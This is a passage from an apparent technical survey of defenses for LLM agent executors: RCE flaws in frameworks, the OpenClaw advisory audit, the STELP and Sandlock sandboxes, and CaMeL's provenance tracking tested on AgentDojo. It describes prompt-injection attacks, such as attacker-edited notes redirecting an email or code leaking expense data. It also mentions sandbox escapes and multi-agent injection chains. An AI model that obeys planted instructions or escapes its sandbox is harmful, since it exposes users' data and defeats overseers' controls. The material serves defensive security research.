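Module shadowing exploits a Python rule that works as intended. Other harm comes from mistakes in the software that turns a model's output into actions. In *Demystifying RCE Vulnerabilities in LLM-Integrated Apps*, Liu, Deng and colleagues (2023) made an early study of mistakes that allow remote code execution, in which an outsider runs code of their choice on someone else's computer. They examined frameworks such as LangChain, which are libraries for building applications around a model. Their software searched each framework's source code for paths from a function that developers normally call to one that executes code.

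*A Survey on Large Language Model (LLM) Security and Privacy* (2023) reports that the first version of the study found 13 faults in six frameworks. An expanded version from 2024 lists 20 faults in 11 frameworks. All but one allowed remote code execution, and the other allowed an attacker to read and write files. The frameworks' developers confirmed 17 of the 20. The usual cause was that the framework ran code from the model without checking or isolating it. A few frameworks had a sandbox, but the researchers escaped from it, and in one case they got around an earlier fix.

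Liu and colleagues then tested 51 public applications. Twenty appeared able to run code, and 16 allowed remote code execution. In 14, an attacker could take full control of the server. The researchers had searched for applications likely to contain the faults, so these numbers don't apply to applications in general. Some applications protected the server by running the model's code in the user's browser. This was rare, perhaps because it slows the first visit and supports fewer libraries.

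An attacker could trigger 17 of the 20 faults with a prompt, so a model that reliably refused to write harmful code would have prevented most of the damage. An attacker could trigger the other three with only an uploaded file or a direct request to the framework, regardless of how the model behaved.

### An audit of OpenClaw

The second study, *Local LLM Agents as Vulnerable Runtimes* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026), looks at faults of this kind in an agent that people install on their own computers. By "runtime" they mean the executor and the code around it that builds prompts, loads add-ons, stores memories and checks permissions. They audited only one program, OpenClaw, and mention a similar agent, Nanobot, which they did not test. The code they scanned was JavaScript and TypeScript, not Python, but it does the same job as the executors in Python systems.

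OpenClaw runs with the full rights of the person who started it. It can run commands, open files, control a browser, send messages and use stored passwords. No internal barrier separates its parts, so a mistake in any of them can expose everything. For example, a permission check that runs after the action it should control gives no protection, even if the model and the tool both work correctly.

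The researchers began with 602 security advisories, which are public notices of a fault, that OpenClaw's developers had published between January 31 and May 15, 2026. They kept the 446 for which they could recover both the fix and the faulty code. The developers and GitHub's reviewers had rated 12 of these as critical, 134 as high, 250 as medium and 50 as low in severity. They had also sorted the faults into 84 standard classes, of which these were the most common:

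| Class of fault | What goes wrong | Advisories |
|---|---|---|
| Authorization bypass | someone gets around a permission check | 77 |
| Path traversal | a file path leads outside the permitted folder | 31 |
| Command injection | outside data becomes part of a command | 30 |
| Faulty access control | the program does not restrict access properly | 21 |
| Request forgery | the program contacts an address it should not | 20 |
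| Missing authorization | the program does not check permission | 18 |
| Resource exhaustion | input can use up memory or processing time | 17 |
| Incomplete denylist | a list of forbidden items leaves some out | 16 |
| Link following | a link in a permitted folder leads to a file outside it | 15 |

Most of these are well-known software faults, and the most common one concerns who may use the agent rather than the model's choice of actions. Another six advisories involve untrusted search paths, a fault closely related to module shadowing.

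Zhang and colleagues argue that even an agent that refuses every dangerous prompt can be exploited through its runtime. In one advisory they cite, the program wrote a web address into an error message, which could reveal private information without any action by the model. Another advisory supports their argument less well, because it involves prompt injection, which the model might resist. In that case, the program copied a folder's name into the system prompt, and an attacker could hide instructions in the name.

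### How well automatic checks found the faults

To find such faults automatically, the researchers wrote rules for two programs that scan source code without running it, Semgrep and CodeQL. They based the rules on 229 advisories from before April 2026 and tested them on 217 later ones:

| Scanner | Usual rules | With the new rules |
|---|---|---|
| Semgrep | 21.7% | 66.8% |
| CodeQL | 13.8% | 75.1% |

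This is a large improvement, measured on advisories that the researchers had not seen when they wrote the rules. But the test was lenient, because it counted a fault as found if the scanner raised any warning in a file that the developers later changed to fix it, even if the warning concerned something else. The test also included no faultless files, so a rule that flagged every file would have scored 100%.

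Semgrep produced 3,473 warnings on the full OpenClaw code from June 2026, and CodeQL produced 3,756. One reviewer checked 25 warnings from each tool and judged three of each 25 (12%) to be correct. This small sample suggests that developers would have to read about eight warnings to find a useful one. Zhang and colleagues accept that the rules are not ready for routine use.

With the new rules, both scanners found 13 of the 15 link-following faults, since the code for these lacks a recognizable check. Faults are harder to find by scanning when the faulty code looks normal. Semgrep found 37.5% of the incomplete denylists and CodeQL 50%, because a scanner can detect a missing item only if its rules specify what the list should contain.

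OpenClaw's developers had already fixed the 446 faults before the audit, so their response to those is on record. Zhang and colleagues commit to telling developers about any new faults before publishing them, but they report no reply about the six correct warnings in the June code. A match with a faulty pattern also does not prove that an attacker could use it.

The study proposes several ways to reduce the false alarms but tested none of them. A scanner could follow untrusted data from the model and its tools through the program, or infer the intended permission rules from the rest of the code. Language models could help write new rules, and records of the agent in use could show which warnings matter.

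The number of advisories reflects how closely people examined OpenClaw as well as how many mistakes it contained. *A Security Analysis of the OpenClaw AI Agent Framework* (2026), a separate study of 470 advisories up to mid-April, attributes part of the increase to a better process for reporting faults and to a wider group of researchers. It also describes a weakness that individual fixes would not remove. OpenClaw did not itself enforce sandbox isolation, so the protection depended entirely on how the user set up the surrounding container. Thirty-nine advisories concerned that boundary, two of them critical and 14 of high severity.

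## Confining the program: STELP and Sandlock

Models don't reliably refuse harmful code or notice planted files, so the executor has to limit what a program can do. Of two defenses from 2026, STELP limits the Python that a program may contain, and Sandlock limits what a running program can do to the computer.

### STELP: three lines of Python

Shinde, Wadhwa and colleagues (2026) developed STELP, an executor for Python programs, at the bank Capital One. The developer lists the kinds of statement, built-in functions, modules and tools that a program may use, and STELP refuses everything else. Meta's Code Shield instead searches for known mistakes, so it can miss mistakes that nobody has listed.

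One of the paper's examples makes two harmless tool calls and then tries to open a network connection. A simplified version might look like this:

```python
article = search_wikipedia("Alan Turing")
add_to_db(article)
__import__("socket")
```

The last line loads Python's networking module. STELP handles the program in these stages:

1. It parses the program into a syntax tree. The first line becomes an assignment that contains a function call, and the other two lines become function calls.
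2. It compares the tree with the permitted kinds of statement. All three lines pass, because `__import__` has the same grammar as any other function call.
3. It replaces each part of the tree with a function of its own that does the same job but adds checks, and runs the result one statement at a time.
4. On the first line, it confirms that `search_wikipedia` is a permitted tool and sends the call to a separate service, which runs the tool and returns the article. The second line stores the article in the database in the same way.
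5. On the third line, it finds that `__import__` is not on the list of permitted functions and stops the program.
6. Another language model turns the error into advice for the model that wrote the program, such as to leave out the `__import__` call.

The separate service keeps the tools away from the generated code. STELP also puts a time limit on each tool call and retries failed calls after increasingly long waits. Retrying is risky for tools that are not idempotent, such as one that issues refunds.

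By the time STELP stops the program, the article is already in the database, so running a corrected version may store it twice. Shinde and colleagues do not describe a way to undo earlier calls.

### STELP's test results

To test STELP, Shinde and colleagues started with 164 safe programs from HumanEval, a set of short Python problems. They had Llama 3.3 70B rewrite each program 12 times, adding a different type of weakness each time, such as an endless loop or code that runs untrusted text. Human reviewers removed the faulty samples, which left 470 unsafe programs.

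| | STELP | Code Shield |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe programs blocked | 100% | 68% |
| Safe programs allowed | 98.1% | 93% |

STELP wrongly blocked only about three safe programs, but the test favored it. The researchers had built its lists around those same programs, permitting only what they needed to run. The unsafe programs were copies of the safe ones with code added, and the added code often used a function not on the list, which caused 311 of the 470 blocks. A company cannot build its lists around programs its model has not written yet, so STELP might block harmless programs more often in practice.

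Some of the unsafe programs were also not very dangerous. In 34 of them, the weakness was writing past the end of a list, which ordinary Python also stops with an error. Another 32 failed to close a file. The comparison with Code Shield is uneven too, since the researchers themselves say Code Shield covers only two of the 12 types of weakness.

In the test, a program could import only eight standard modules, could not open files, and had to finish within 200 milliseconds. STELP also rejected any loop that began with `while True`. This catches many endless loops, but it also rejects plenty of ordinary programs that exit such a loop with `break`.

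Strict limits may cause little trouble when the tasks are narrow. *DrugClaw and DrugAudit* (2026) describes a system that answers questions about medicines. The system permits only four modules and bans `while` loops, yet its checker rejected fewer than 1% of the programs the model wrote. Models can often fix a rejected program. With feedback from STELP, Llama 3.3 70B repaired 90.2% of samples in fewer than two retries, although about 8% needed more than ten.

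Shinde and colleagues also ran 361 programs in STELP, all selected to fit its lists, and the output was correct for every one. This is good evidence that STELP runs permitted programs correctly, but not that it can run most Python programs.

STELP added a median delay of 0.19 milliseconds across 262 programs. The mean was 4.93 milliseconds because a few programs slowed down a lot, the worst taking 520 milliseconds longer than in ordinary Python. Most tool calls take far longer than the median delay, so it would rarely matter for programs that mainly call tools. Programs that compute in long loops could slow down more, since loops were among the statements that STELP slowed most.

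A more serious concern is whether an attacker could escape from STELP. The test programs contained common weaknesses, not attacks designed with knowledge of how STELP worked. Attackers could escape smolagents' restricted interpreter, and other developers expect similar problems. *DrugClaw and DrugAudit* adds a further barrier because a program might reach the surrounding process through Python's internal objects. *EffGen* (2026), a framework for agents that use small models, recommends running its restricted interpreter inside a container. Shinde and colleagues also recommend several layers of protection.

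STELP might not stop module shadowing either. It approves modules by name, and `random` was on its list of approved modules in the test. Unless STELP also controls where Python looks for modules, a planted `random.py` could pass the check.

### Sandlock: restricting the process

*Sandlock* (Wang and Zheng, 2026) restricts the system calls a program can make. A system call is a request to the kernel, the core of the operating system, and a process has to make one to open a file, contact another computer or start another program. Sandlock doesn't examine the program's code, so its rules apply however the Python is written, and also to programs in other languages.

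Sandlock is meant for agents that run on a developer's own Linux computer, which also holds passwords and private files. Such an agent may run dozens of short commands a minute, so a sandbox that starts slowly would cause noticeable delays. Sandlock also does not need administrator rights, which developers often lack on their work computers.

Its threat model, the set of attacks it is supposed to withstand, assumes that an attacker may have influenced the program or the data it reads. It also assumes that the kernel, Sandlock itself and the software running the agent are trustworthy. Wang and Zheng exclude several dangers:

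- flaws in the kernel
- leaks through side channels, such as the timing of operations
- attackers who already have special rights on the machine
- deliberate attempts to use up resources that the whole kernel shares

The kernel enforces the simpler rules by itself, through two existing Linux features. One is Landlock, which limits the folders a process may read or write and the network ports it may use. According to Salaün (2026), in *Landlock*, part of the Linux documentation, a process cannot remove these limits once they are in place, and any program it starts inherits them. The other feature, seccomp, blocks chosen system calls completely. Sandlock leaves more complicated decisions to a supervisor, a separate process that can examine a system call before it takes effect:

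| | Kernel enforces | Supervisor enforces |
|---|---|---|
| Files | which folders the program may read or write | whether changes go into a temporary copy |
| Network | which TCP ports the program may use | which hosts and web requests are allowed |
| System calls | which calls are always forbidden | which calls depend on their arguments |
| Resources | number of open files | memory, processor time and number of processes |

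The temporary copy lets a developer inspect the program's changes and then keep or discard them. Only file changes can be discarded this way, so discarding them would not take back a message the program had already sent.

Folder rules often need exceptions. For example, a coding agent has to change files in its project but may have no reason to alter the project's version history. According to *Harness Engineering*, OpenAI's Codex makes that history read-only even inside a folder the agent is allowed to change.

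### Why some decisions depend on arguments

Landlock can allow a program to use port 443, the usual port for secure websites, but it cannot distinguish a company's server from an attacker's on the same port. The program reaches both through the `connect` system call, and only the address argument differs. So when a developer allows only certain hosts, Sandlock pauses each `connect` call while the supervisor checks the address.

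This check is difficult because the argument only points to the address in the program's memory. Another part of the program could change the address after the check but before the kernel reads it. To prevent this, the supervisor copies the address, checks the copy, and uses that copy to make the connection itself. Sandlock also looks up the addresses of permitted hosts once, at the start, so nobody can later redirect a permitted name to another computer.

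Starting a new program raises a similar problem, since the same system call can start a harmless test or a download. Before reading the command, Sandlock freezes anything that could change it. If it cannot, it refuses the call.

Developers can write a Python function that responds to these events. For example, installing software may need the network but testing it may not, so the function could remove network access when the tests begin. Blocking commands by name is unreliable, as it is with Claude Code's command filters. Wang and Zheng recommend using the name as a signal to tighten the other limits, which still apply if a tool is renamed.

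Sandlock can also limit web requests by type and path, for example by letting a program read a page but not post to it. Most websites encrypt their traffic, so Sandlock can apply these rules to them only if the developer installs a certificate that lets it read the requests. Otherwise, it can control only which addresses the program contacts.

### Sandlock's overhead and weaknesses

Wang and Zheng ran ten checks on Sandlock, such as reading files inside and outside the permitted folders and contacting listed and unlisted hosts. It correctly allowed or blocked the action in all ten. This confirms that the basic rules work, but the checks were simple and did not include a determined attempt to break out.

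In tests on the researchers' computer, Sandlock added about 5 milliseconds to the start of a small program. The total time with Docker, a widely used container system, was about 44 times as long as with Sandlock. A database handled 75,200 write requests per second with Sandlock and 75,500 without it, but reached only about 76% of its normal speed with Docker.

Messages that pass through the supervisor are slower. A small message and its reply took 55 microseconds with Sandlock, compared with 20 without it and 19 with Docker. The extra 35 microseconds would not matter to an agent waiting for a language model, which takes at least a tenth of a second to respond.

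Sandlock's resource limits are weaker than its file rules. It estimates memory use from the amounts a program requests through certain system calls, so it can miss growth that happens in other ways. Wang and Zheng consider these limits adequate for buggy programs but recommend the kernel's own resource controls against deliberate attacks. Sandlock requires Linux 6.12 or later because older versions lack some of the Landlock features it needs.

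Some of the supervisor's work may become unnecessary as Linux develops. Wang and Zheng sent all permitted UDP traffic through the supervisor because Landlock could not restrict UDP. Salaün documents a newer version of Landlock that can limit UDP ports directly.

### What each kind of sandbox still shares

STELP is a restricted interpreter, and Sandlock is a set of limits on an ordinary process. The other common choices separate more of the operating system:

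| Kind of sandbox | What it isolates | What it still shares |
|---|---|---|
| Restricted interpreter (STELP) | the Python features, modules and functions a program may use | the process it runs in, and everything that process can reach |
| Restricted process (Sandlock) | files, network addresses and system calls | the computer's kernel and any permitted files |
| Container (Docker) | the program's view of files, processes and the network | the computer's kernel |
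| Container with its own kernel layer (gVisor) | the same, plus the handling of system calls | the hardware, and the computer's kernel for a limited set of requests |
| Virtual machine (Firecracker) | a whole operating system with its own kernel | the hardware and the software that runs the virtual machine |

The main weakness of an ordinary container is that it shares a kernel with the host. One flaw in that kernel can be enough for a program to escape, so *Containing the Autonomous Operator* (2026) recommends stronger isolation for agents that run generated code. It also recommends a new sandbox for each session, because data left in an old one could affect the next user.

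A container with its own kernel layer adds a second barrier. gVisor, for example, reimplements much of the Linux kernel and handles the sandboxed program's system calls itself. To break out, an attacker would have to exploit flaws in both gVisor and the real kernel, which share no code. However, some programs run more slowly under gVisor or need features it lacks.

A virtual machine starts its own kernel, which takes more memory. MicroVMs, which are stripped-down virtual machines, reduce this extra memory use. Wang and Zheng put typical start-up times at about 100 milliseconds for Firecracker, 200 for gVisor and 300 for Docker, so stronger isolation does not necessarily mean a slower start. However, all virtual machines on a computer share its processor, and according to gVisor's *Security Model*, hardware side channels can affect native, sandboxed and virtualized code.

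Andronchik and Lokhmakov (2026), in *AI Code Sandboxes*, measured some of these differences in five products. They ran 28 probes in each to see whether a program inside could read details of the host computer:

| Product | Kind of sandbox | Host details exposed |
|---|---|---|
| E2B | virtual machine | 0 |
| Microsandbox | virtual machine | 0 |
| Arrakis | virtual machine | 1 |
| gVisor | container with its own kernel layer | 2 |
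| Daytona | container | 10 |

The ten details from Daytona included the kernel version and the serial numbers of the disks. Such details can help an attacker choose a known flaw, though reading them is not itself an escape. The product's settings matter as well as its type. Daytona ran containers in a privileged mode that disables Docker's usual filter on system calls, and developers could not restore the filter without changing Daytona's code.

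Wang and Zheng themselves recommend a microVM over Sandlock when a service runs programs from many customers who may be hostile. However, *Airlock* (Abdollahi, Al Sadi and colleagues, 2026) cites cases in which agents escaped from virtual machines as well as containers. Commercial sandboxes also had flaws in 2026, including one that researchers found in Vercel Sandbox, as Smalley (2026) reported in *Sandbox vulnerability gives rogue AI agents a path to escape*.

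In *SideKernel*, Prasakis (2026) informally surveyed 68 people who use coding agents and found that fewer than 40% ran them in a sandbox. The respondents came largely from the researcher's own network, so the true share could be quite different. Claude Code's operating-system sandbox was still optional in July 2026, according to *Harness Engineering*.

### Harm through permitted calls

Prasakis distinguishes between protecting the computer from a program and protecting the data that the program has been given. Strong isolation helps most with protecting the computer. To protect the data, the developer also has to control where the program can send it, and even a strict list of approved addresses may not be enough.

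Suppose a company lets programs read employees' expenses and send emails to its accountant. A prompt injection in an expense report might lead the model to write this:

```python
report = get_expenses(user_id="E-12", quarter="Q3")
send_email(to="accountant@example.com", body=report)
```

This could be what the user wanted, or it could send the accountant private details that nobody meant to share. STELP would run the program because both tools are on its list. Sandlock would allow it if the servers behind the tools were permitted, and a virtual machine with access to the same tools would not stop it either. None of them can check whether the user wanted this employee's expenses to go to the accountant.

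The same problem arises with direct connections. An approved website may host pages or accounts that belong to an attacker, so data sent there can still reach the attacker. Sandlock's rules can reduce this risk by restricting request types and paths, but they cannot determine whether the contents of a permitted request are appropriate.

Stronger isolation doesn't remove this limit. The gVisor project warns that an attacker who takes over a sandboxed program still has whatever access the sandbox allows. Airlock runs its security checks in a separate virtual machine, where they are meant to keep working even if the agent takes over its own machine, but Abdollahi and colleagues exclude the misuse of permitted remote services from their guarantees.

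With Sandlock, a developer can reduce the risk of leaking private data by splitting a task between two processes, one that reads private files without network access and another that uses the network without access to those files. A program that only adds up expenses, for instance, doesn't need the network. But if the first process passes its results to the second, an attacker who controls the first could hide private data in those results. Sandlock doesn't restrict the content that passes between processes, so preventing such leaks requires rules that follow the data from one tool to the next.

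## CaMeL: an interpreter that tracks where data came from

STELP and Sandlock would both let a program email an employee's expenses to the accountant, because each call is permitted. To prevent such a leak, the executor must track where each value came from and who may see it. *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues, 2025) presented CaMeL (short for "capabilities for machine learning"), an executor that does this. CaMeL also keeps untrusted text away from the model that writes the program. It stops nearly all the attacks in a standard benchmark, but with its policies switched on it also stops many legitimate tasks.

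### Two models and an interpreter

Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, traces part of the design to his 2023 proposal. A privileged model reads the user's request and chooses which tools to call, but doesn't receive their output. Emails, web pages and other untrusted data go only to a quarantined model, which has no tools and so can't act on any injection they contain.

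In CaMeL, the privileged model writes its whole plan as a program in a restricted form of Python. The program can call the quarantined model like any other function and specify the type of answer it needs, such as an email address. CaMeL's own interpreter works through the program's syntax tree, as STELP does, but also attaches two labels to every value. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) describes these as the value's sources and its readers, the people who may see it. Before each tool call, the interpreter runs a policy, a Python function that allows or denies the call based on the arguments and their labels.

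The privileged model writes code to handle results it never reads, so the tool definitions must describe what each tool returns. Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, had to add these descriptions to their benchmarks, as CaMeL's developers had done. This design also helps privacy, because the company that runs the privileged model never receives the user's documents, and a smaller quarantined model could run on the user's own computer.

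### Sending Bob a document

The CaMeL paper uses the example of a user who asks the assistant to send Bob the document he requested at their last meeting. Bob's address and the name of the document are in the meeting notes. The privileged model might write this program (the function names here are invented):

```python
notes = find_notes("last meeting with Bob")
name = ask_quarantined("Which document did Bob request?", notes, str)
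address = ask_quarantined("What is Bob's address?", notes, EmailStr)
document = fetch_document(name)
send_email(recipient=address, body="As requested", attachment=document)
```

As the interpreter runs each line, it would label the values roughly like this:

| Value | Sources | Trusted | Readers |
|---|---|---|---|
| `"As requested"` | the program itself | yes | anyone |
| `notes` | the notes file, which others can edit | no | people with access to the notes |
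| `name`, `address` | the notes, through the quarantined model | no | people with access to the notes |
| `document` | the drive, and the notes through `name` | no | people with access to both files |

The first four lines only read data, so a typical policy would allow them. The last line sends data out, and its policy might be:

```python
def check_send_email(recipient, attachment):
    if is_trusted(recipient):              # address came from the user
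        return Allowed()
    if recipient in readers(attachment):   # may already see the document
        return Allowed()
    return Denied("Recipient may not read this document")
```

Suppose an attacker has edited the notes to give a different address for Bob. The quarantined model extracts this address, which has the correct format. But the address came from the notes, so it isn't trusted, and its owner isn't among the document's readers. The interpreter therefore denies the call, and the application can ask the user whether to send the email anyway.

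If the notes contain Bob's real address and he already has access to the document, CaMeL sends the email without asking the user. If he doesn't have access, which may be why he asked for the document, the policy denies the call for the same reason it denied the attacker's. Only the user can tell Bob's call from the attacker's, by reading the address.

The attacker could also change the document's name to that of another document. If Bob may read that document, the program will send him the wrong file, because the policy controls who receives the data but doesn't check whether it is the data the user meant.

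### What CaMeL guarantees

Peters-Gill and colleagues, who include one of CaMeL's developers, define the main guarantee as control-flow integrity. The user's request and other trusted information determine the program, and the agent can make only the tool calls in it. The program for Bob contains no call that deletes files, so nothing in the notes can cause a deletion. Untrusted data can still change the values passed to a call and decide which branch of an `if` statement runs. The policies limit the damage from this, so the second part of the guarantee depends on how good they are.

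Several assumptions underlie the guarantee:

- The user's request is honest. If a user pastes an attacker's text into it, the privileged model reads that text as an instruction.
- The tool definitions are honest too, since the privileged model relies on them.
- Developers have labelled the output of each tool correctly.
- The interpreter follows the labels without mistakes.

### The AgentDojo benchmark

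Researchers usually test CaMeL on *AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark of 97 tasks for an assistant with simulated tools. The tasks are divided into suites for office work, the messaging service Slack, travel and banking. One task is to pay a bill described in a file. Each suite also has a set of attackers' goals, such as sending as much money as possible to the attacker's account. Pairing every task with every goal in the same suite gave 629 attack cases in the first version, and later versions have more. A program checks the agent's answer and the final state of the simulated accounts and files, so an injection cannot mislead the judge, as it might if the judge were a model.

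Odersky, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents*, reproduce the CaMeL paper's own results for two models:

| Suite | Gemini 2.5 Pro, tasks | Gemini 2.5 Pro, attacks | o4-mini, tasks | o4-mini, attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Office work | 53.8% | 0 of 574 | 81.4% | 0 of 574 |
| Slack | 48.6% | 0 of 105 | 68.6% | 0 of 105 |
| Travel | 1.4% | 0 of 140 | 74.3% | 0 of 140 |
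| Banking | 52.8% | 0 of 144 | 62.5% | 1 of 144 |

The task figures appear to come from runs under attack, because 52.8% is 76 of 144 attacked runs but is not a whole number of the 16 banking tasks. Overall, Gemini completed the user's task in about 45% of runs and o4-mini in about 76%. Gemini completed 64.3% of the travel runs in a different system that Odersky and colleagues built, so its failure on travel was not simply due to a weak model.

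Other researchers have since run CaMeL themselves. *Kairos* (2026) compares it with an undefended agent, and *SecureClaw* (2026) reports an adapted version. Nikolaou and colleagues ran it with Claude Haiku 4.5 and no attacks. Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026), in *The LLMbda Calculus*, tested the banking suite with GPT-5.2, with CaMeL's policies off and on. The task figures below are for runs without attacks:

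| Test | Tasks completed | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Kairos, no defense | 87.0% | 28.3% |
| Kairos, CaMeL with policies | 40.4% | 0.4% |
| SecureClaw, CaMeL | 29.9% | 0 of 629 |
| Nikolaou and colleagues, CaMeL | 50.5% | not tested |
| Garby and colleagues, policies off | 66.7% | 1 of 240 |
| Garby and colleagues, policies on | 37.5% | 0 of 231 |

The security results agree closely, and so do the findings that CaMeL completes about half of the tasks or fewer when its policies are on. The banking figures are imprecise, with margins of error of more than 20 points, but a second model had a similar drop, from 70.8% to 37.5%.

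In Nikolaou and colleagues' run, CaMeL completed 49 of the 97 tasks. In 22, the program didn't do what the user wanted, which a stronger model might fix. Policies blocked at least 17 others and probably most of the remaining nine. A real user might have approved some of the blocked calls, so these scores may understate how useful CaMeL would be in practice, though the user would have to answer more questions.

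Planning without seeing any data also lowers task success. Peters-Gill and colleagues ran groups of agents under CaMeL, with no policies, on a separate benchmark of industrial tasks. Success fell by 21.6 points on average across five models, and by 13.4 points for the two strongest, GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5.

CaMeL also uses more tokens, although calling tools through a program usually saves them. According to *Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025), the median AgentDojo task with GPT-4o took 2.82 times as many input tokens and 2.73 times as many output tokens with CaMeL as with no defense.

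The low attack rates may not all be due to CaMeL's policies. Garby and colleagues found that 97 of the 144 banking cases required a tool call that would never appear in a program for the user's task, so separating the two models should stop them without any policy. Some recent models also resist these attacks without CaMeL. In a version of AgentDojo for groups of agents, none of 949 attacks succeeded against GPT-5.5. But Peters-Gill and colleagues caution that attackers who adapt their methods have beaten every leading model in larger tests. Control-flow integrity doesn't depend on how persuasive the injection is, which is the main reason to prefer it to training models to resist injections or using filters to detect them.

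### Writing policies and approving exceptions

Somebody has to write and maintain CaMeL's policies. For AgentDojo's 74 tools, Nikolaou and colleagues count 28 CaMeL policies for functions with side effects and another 46 functions whose output needs labels. Some labels are complicated. For instance, a calendar event's description may be trustworthy if the user wrote it but not if somebody else did. Tallam and Miller (2025) warn in *Operationalizing CaMeL* that a company with hundreds of tools could end up with duplicated and inconsistent policies.

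Users may also approve requests without reading them. Willison mentions that the security researcher Troy Hunt fell for a phishing attack when tired from jet lag. In the example with Bob, a tired user might well approve the attacker's address.

CaMeL's developers concede both points. They write that prompt injections "are not fully solved", because users have to specify and maintain policies and may tire of approving actions. Tallam and Miller suggest asking for a light confirmation before minor changes and reserving strict checks for irreversible actions, but they did not test this on CaMeL. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026) tested a different remedy, in which the planner is given the policies in advance so that it can look for a permitted way to do the task. This planner relied less on human approval and completed more tasks than earlier defenses that enforced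 the same policies without giving them to the planner.

### When the instructions are in the data

The privileged model can't plan some tasks from the user's request alone. If a user asks the assistant to follow the instructions in a file, the model can't plan the steps because it never sees the file. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026), two of whom also worked on CaMeL, call this a fundamental limitation of such designs.

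In Garby and colleagues' tests, the privileged model got around this on a task of this kind by writing a loop that could carry out whatever instructions the file contained, for any of the tools. The program was legitimate under CaMeL's rules, but it gave control back to whoever wrote the file. Two attacks succeeded this way with the policies off, and none did with them on.

Garby and colleagues' own system lets the program mark a particular untrusted value as trusted. The model must decide this when it writes the program, before untrusted data can influence it. With GPT-5.2, the system completed 75% of the banking tasks. Across three models, two of 1,296 attacks succeeded. In both, the user had asked the agent to pay a bill by following the instructions in a file, and the attacker had replaced the file's contents. CaMeL's developers treat this case as outside their threat model. Labeling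 the data can't resolve it, because the user did ask the agent to follow the file.

Foerster and colleagues extended CaMeL to agents that operate a computer by looking at the screen. Since the privileged model can't see the screen, it writes branches in advance for whatever might appear, such as a cookie notice. These programs contained 41 tool calls on average, compared with about five on AgentDojo. With the defense, the agents retained up to 57% of the performance that leading models achieved without it. An attacker could still get the agent to click an advertisement by disguising it as a cookie notice, because the program already had a branch for closing such notices. Policies help little here, since a click at a given position could do anything.

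### Misleading text

An injection can also do harm without any tool call, by changing what the user reads. Tallam and Miller give the example of a document with a hidden instruction to forward the document to an outside address. A summary might include the instruction, and the user might follow it. CaMeL's labels don't prevent this, because the user is allowed to read the document.

In a similar AgentDojo case, an attacker plants a recommendation for one hotel in the reviews of another. When Odersky and colleagues tested their own system, the agent booked the right hotel but quoted the reviews. The benchmark counted the attack as a success because the answer mentioned the attacker's hotel. According to Garby and colleagues, one of the CaMeL paper's two successful attacks had the same cause. A user who trusted the quoted review could choose the wrong hotel next time, although it is reasonable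 to call this a quirk of the scoring, since the booking was correct. Tallam and Miller recommend scanning every answer for suspicious text, but such a scan could miss some of it, as other filters do.

### Gaps in the labels

CaMeL has no mathematical proof that its labels are always right, and its developers call formalizing the system a crucial next step. Garby and colleagues found several gaps in the interpreter. When a program inserts an untrusted value into longer text, CaMeL can treat the result as trusted. This could matter in practice because ordinary programs often build text this way. A program can also reveal a secret through a line that it skips, since CaMeL updates a variable's label only on the branch that runs. An injection could not add the lines needed for this, so the privileged model would have to write them.

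Information can also leak outside the interpreter. If a program fails, CaMeL asks the privileged model to try again, and whether the policy blocked the last attempt can reveal something about private data. CaMeL censors error messages to limit this, but offers no formal guarantee. Garby and colleagues designed a separate programming language for agents, with its own interpreter written in Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs. They proved that private data cannot influence the public output of programs in this language, except by affecting whether a program finishes. The proof does not cover CaMeL's Python interpreter.

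CaMeL checks each call when the program reaches it, so a program may have already made several changes before a policy stops it. Nikolaou and colleagues added CaMeLoT, which examines the whole program before it runs and can also enforce rules about order, for example that an agent must get approval before disconnecting a computer. In a test the researchers designed around such rules, CaMeLoT caught all seven unsafe plans, while a simplified CaMeL caught one. CaMeLoT could fully reproduce only 22 of CaMeL's 28 policies, because some depend on facts known only at run time, so CaMeL's own checks are still needed.

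### Agents that call other agents

CaMeL's guarantee covers one agent, and Peters-Gill and colleagues showed that it can fail when several work together. In their example, a user asks for a summary of job applicants to be sent to a colleague. One agent reads the database, a second coordinates the work, and a third sends messages. All three use CaMeL without policies. The database contains a hidden injection, which ends up in the summary. The coordinating agent never follows it, but its program copies the summary into its request to the third agent. That agent treats the request as coming from its user, so its privileged model reads the injection as an instruction and also emails the data to the attacker.

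Their solution divides each request into an instruction that the receiving agent's privileged model can read and a set of values that it can't. The interpreter refuses any instruction that depends on a tool's output. On the multi-agent version of AgentDojo, 36.1% of attacks succeeded against GPT-4.1 with no defense, 0.5% when each agent used CaMeL separately, and none with the divided requests. Dividing the requests lowered success on the industrial tasks by a further 3.2 points on average.
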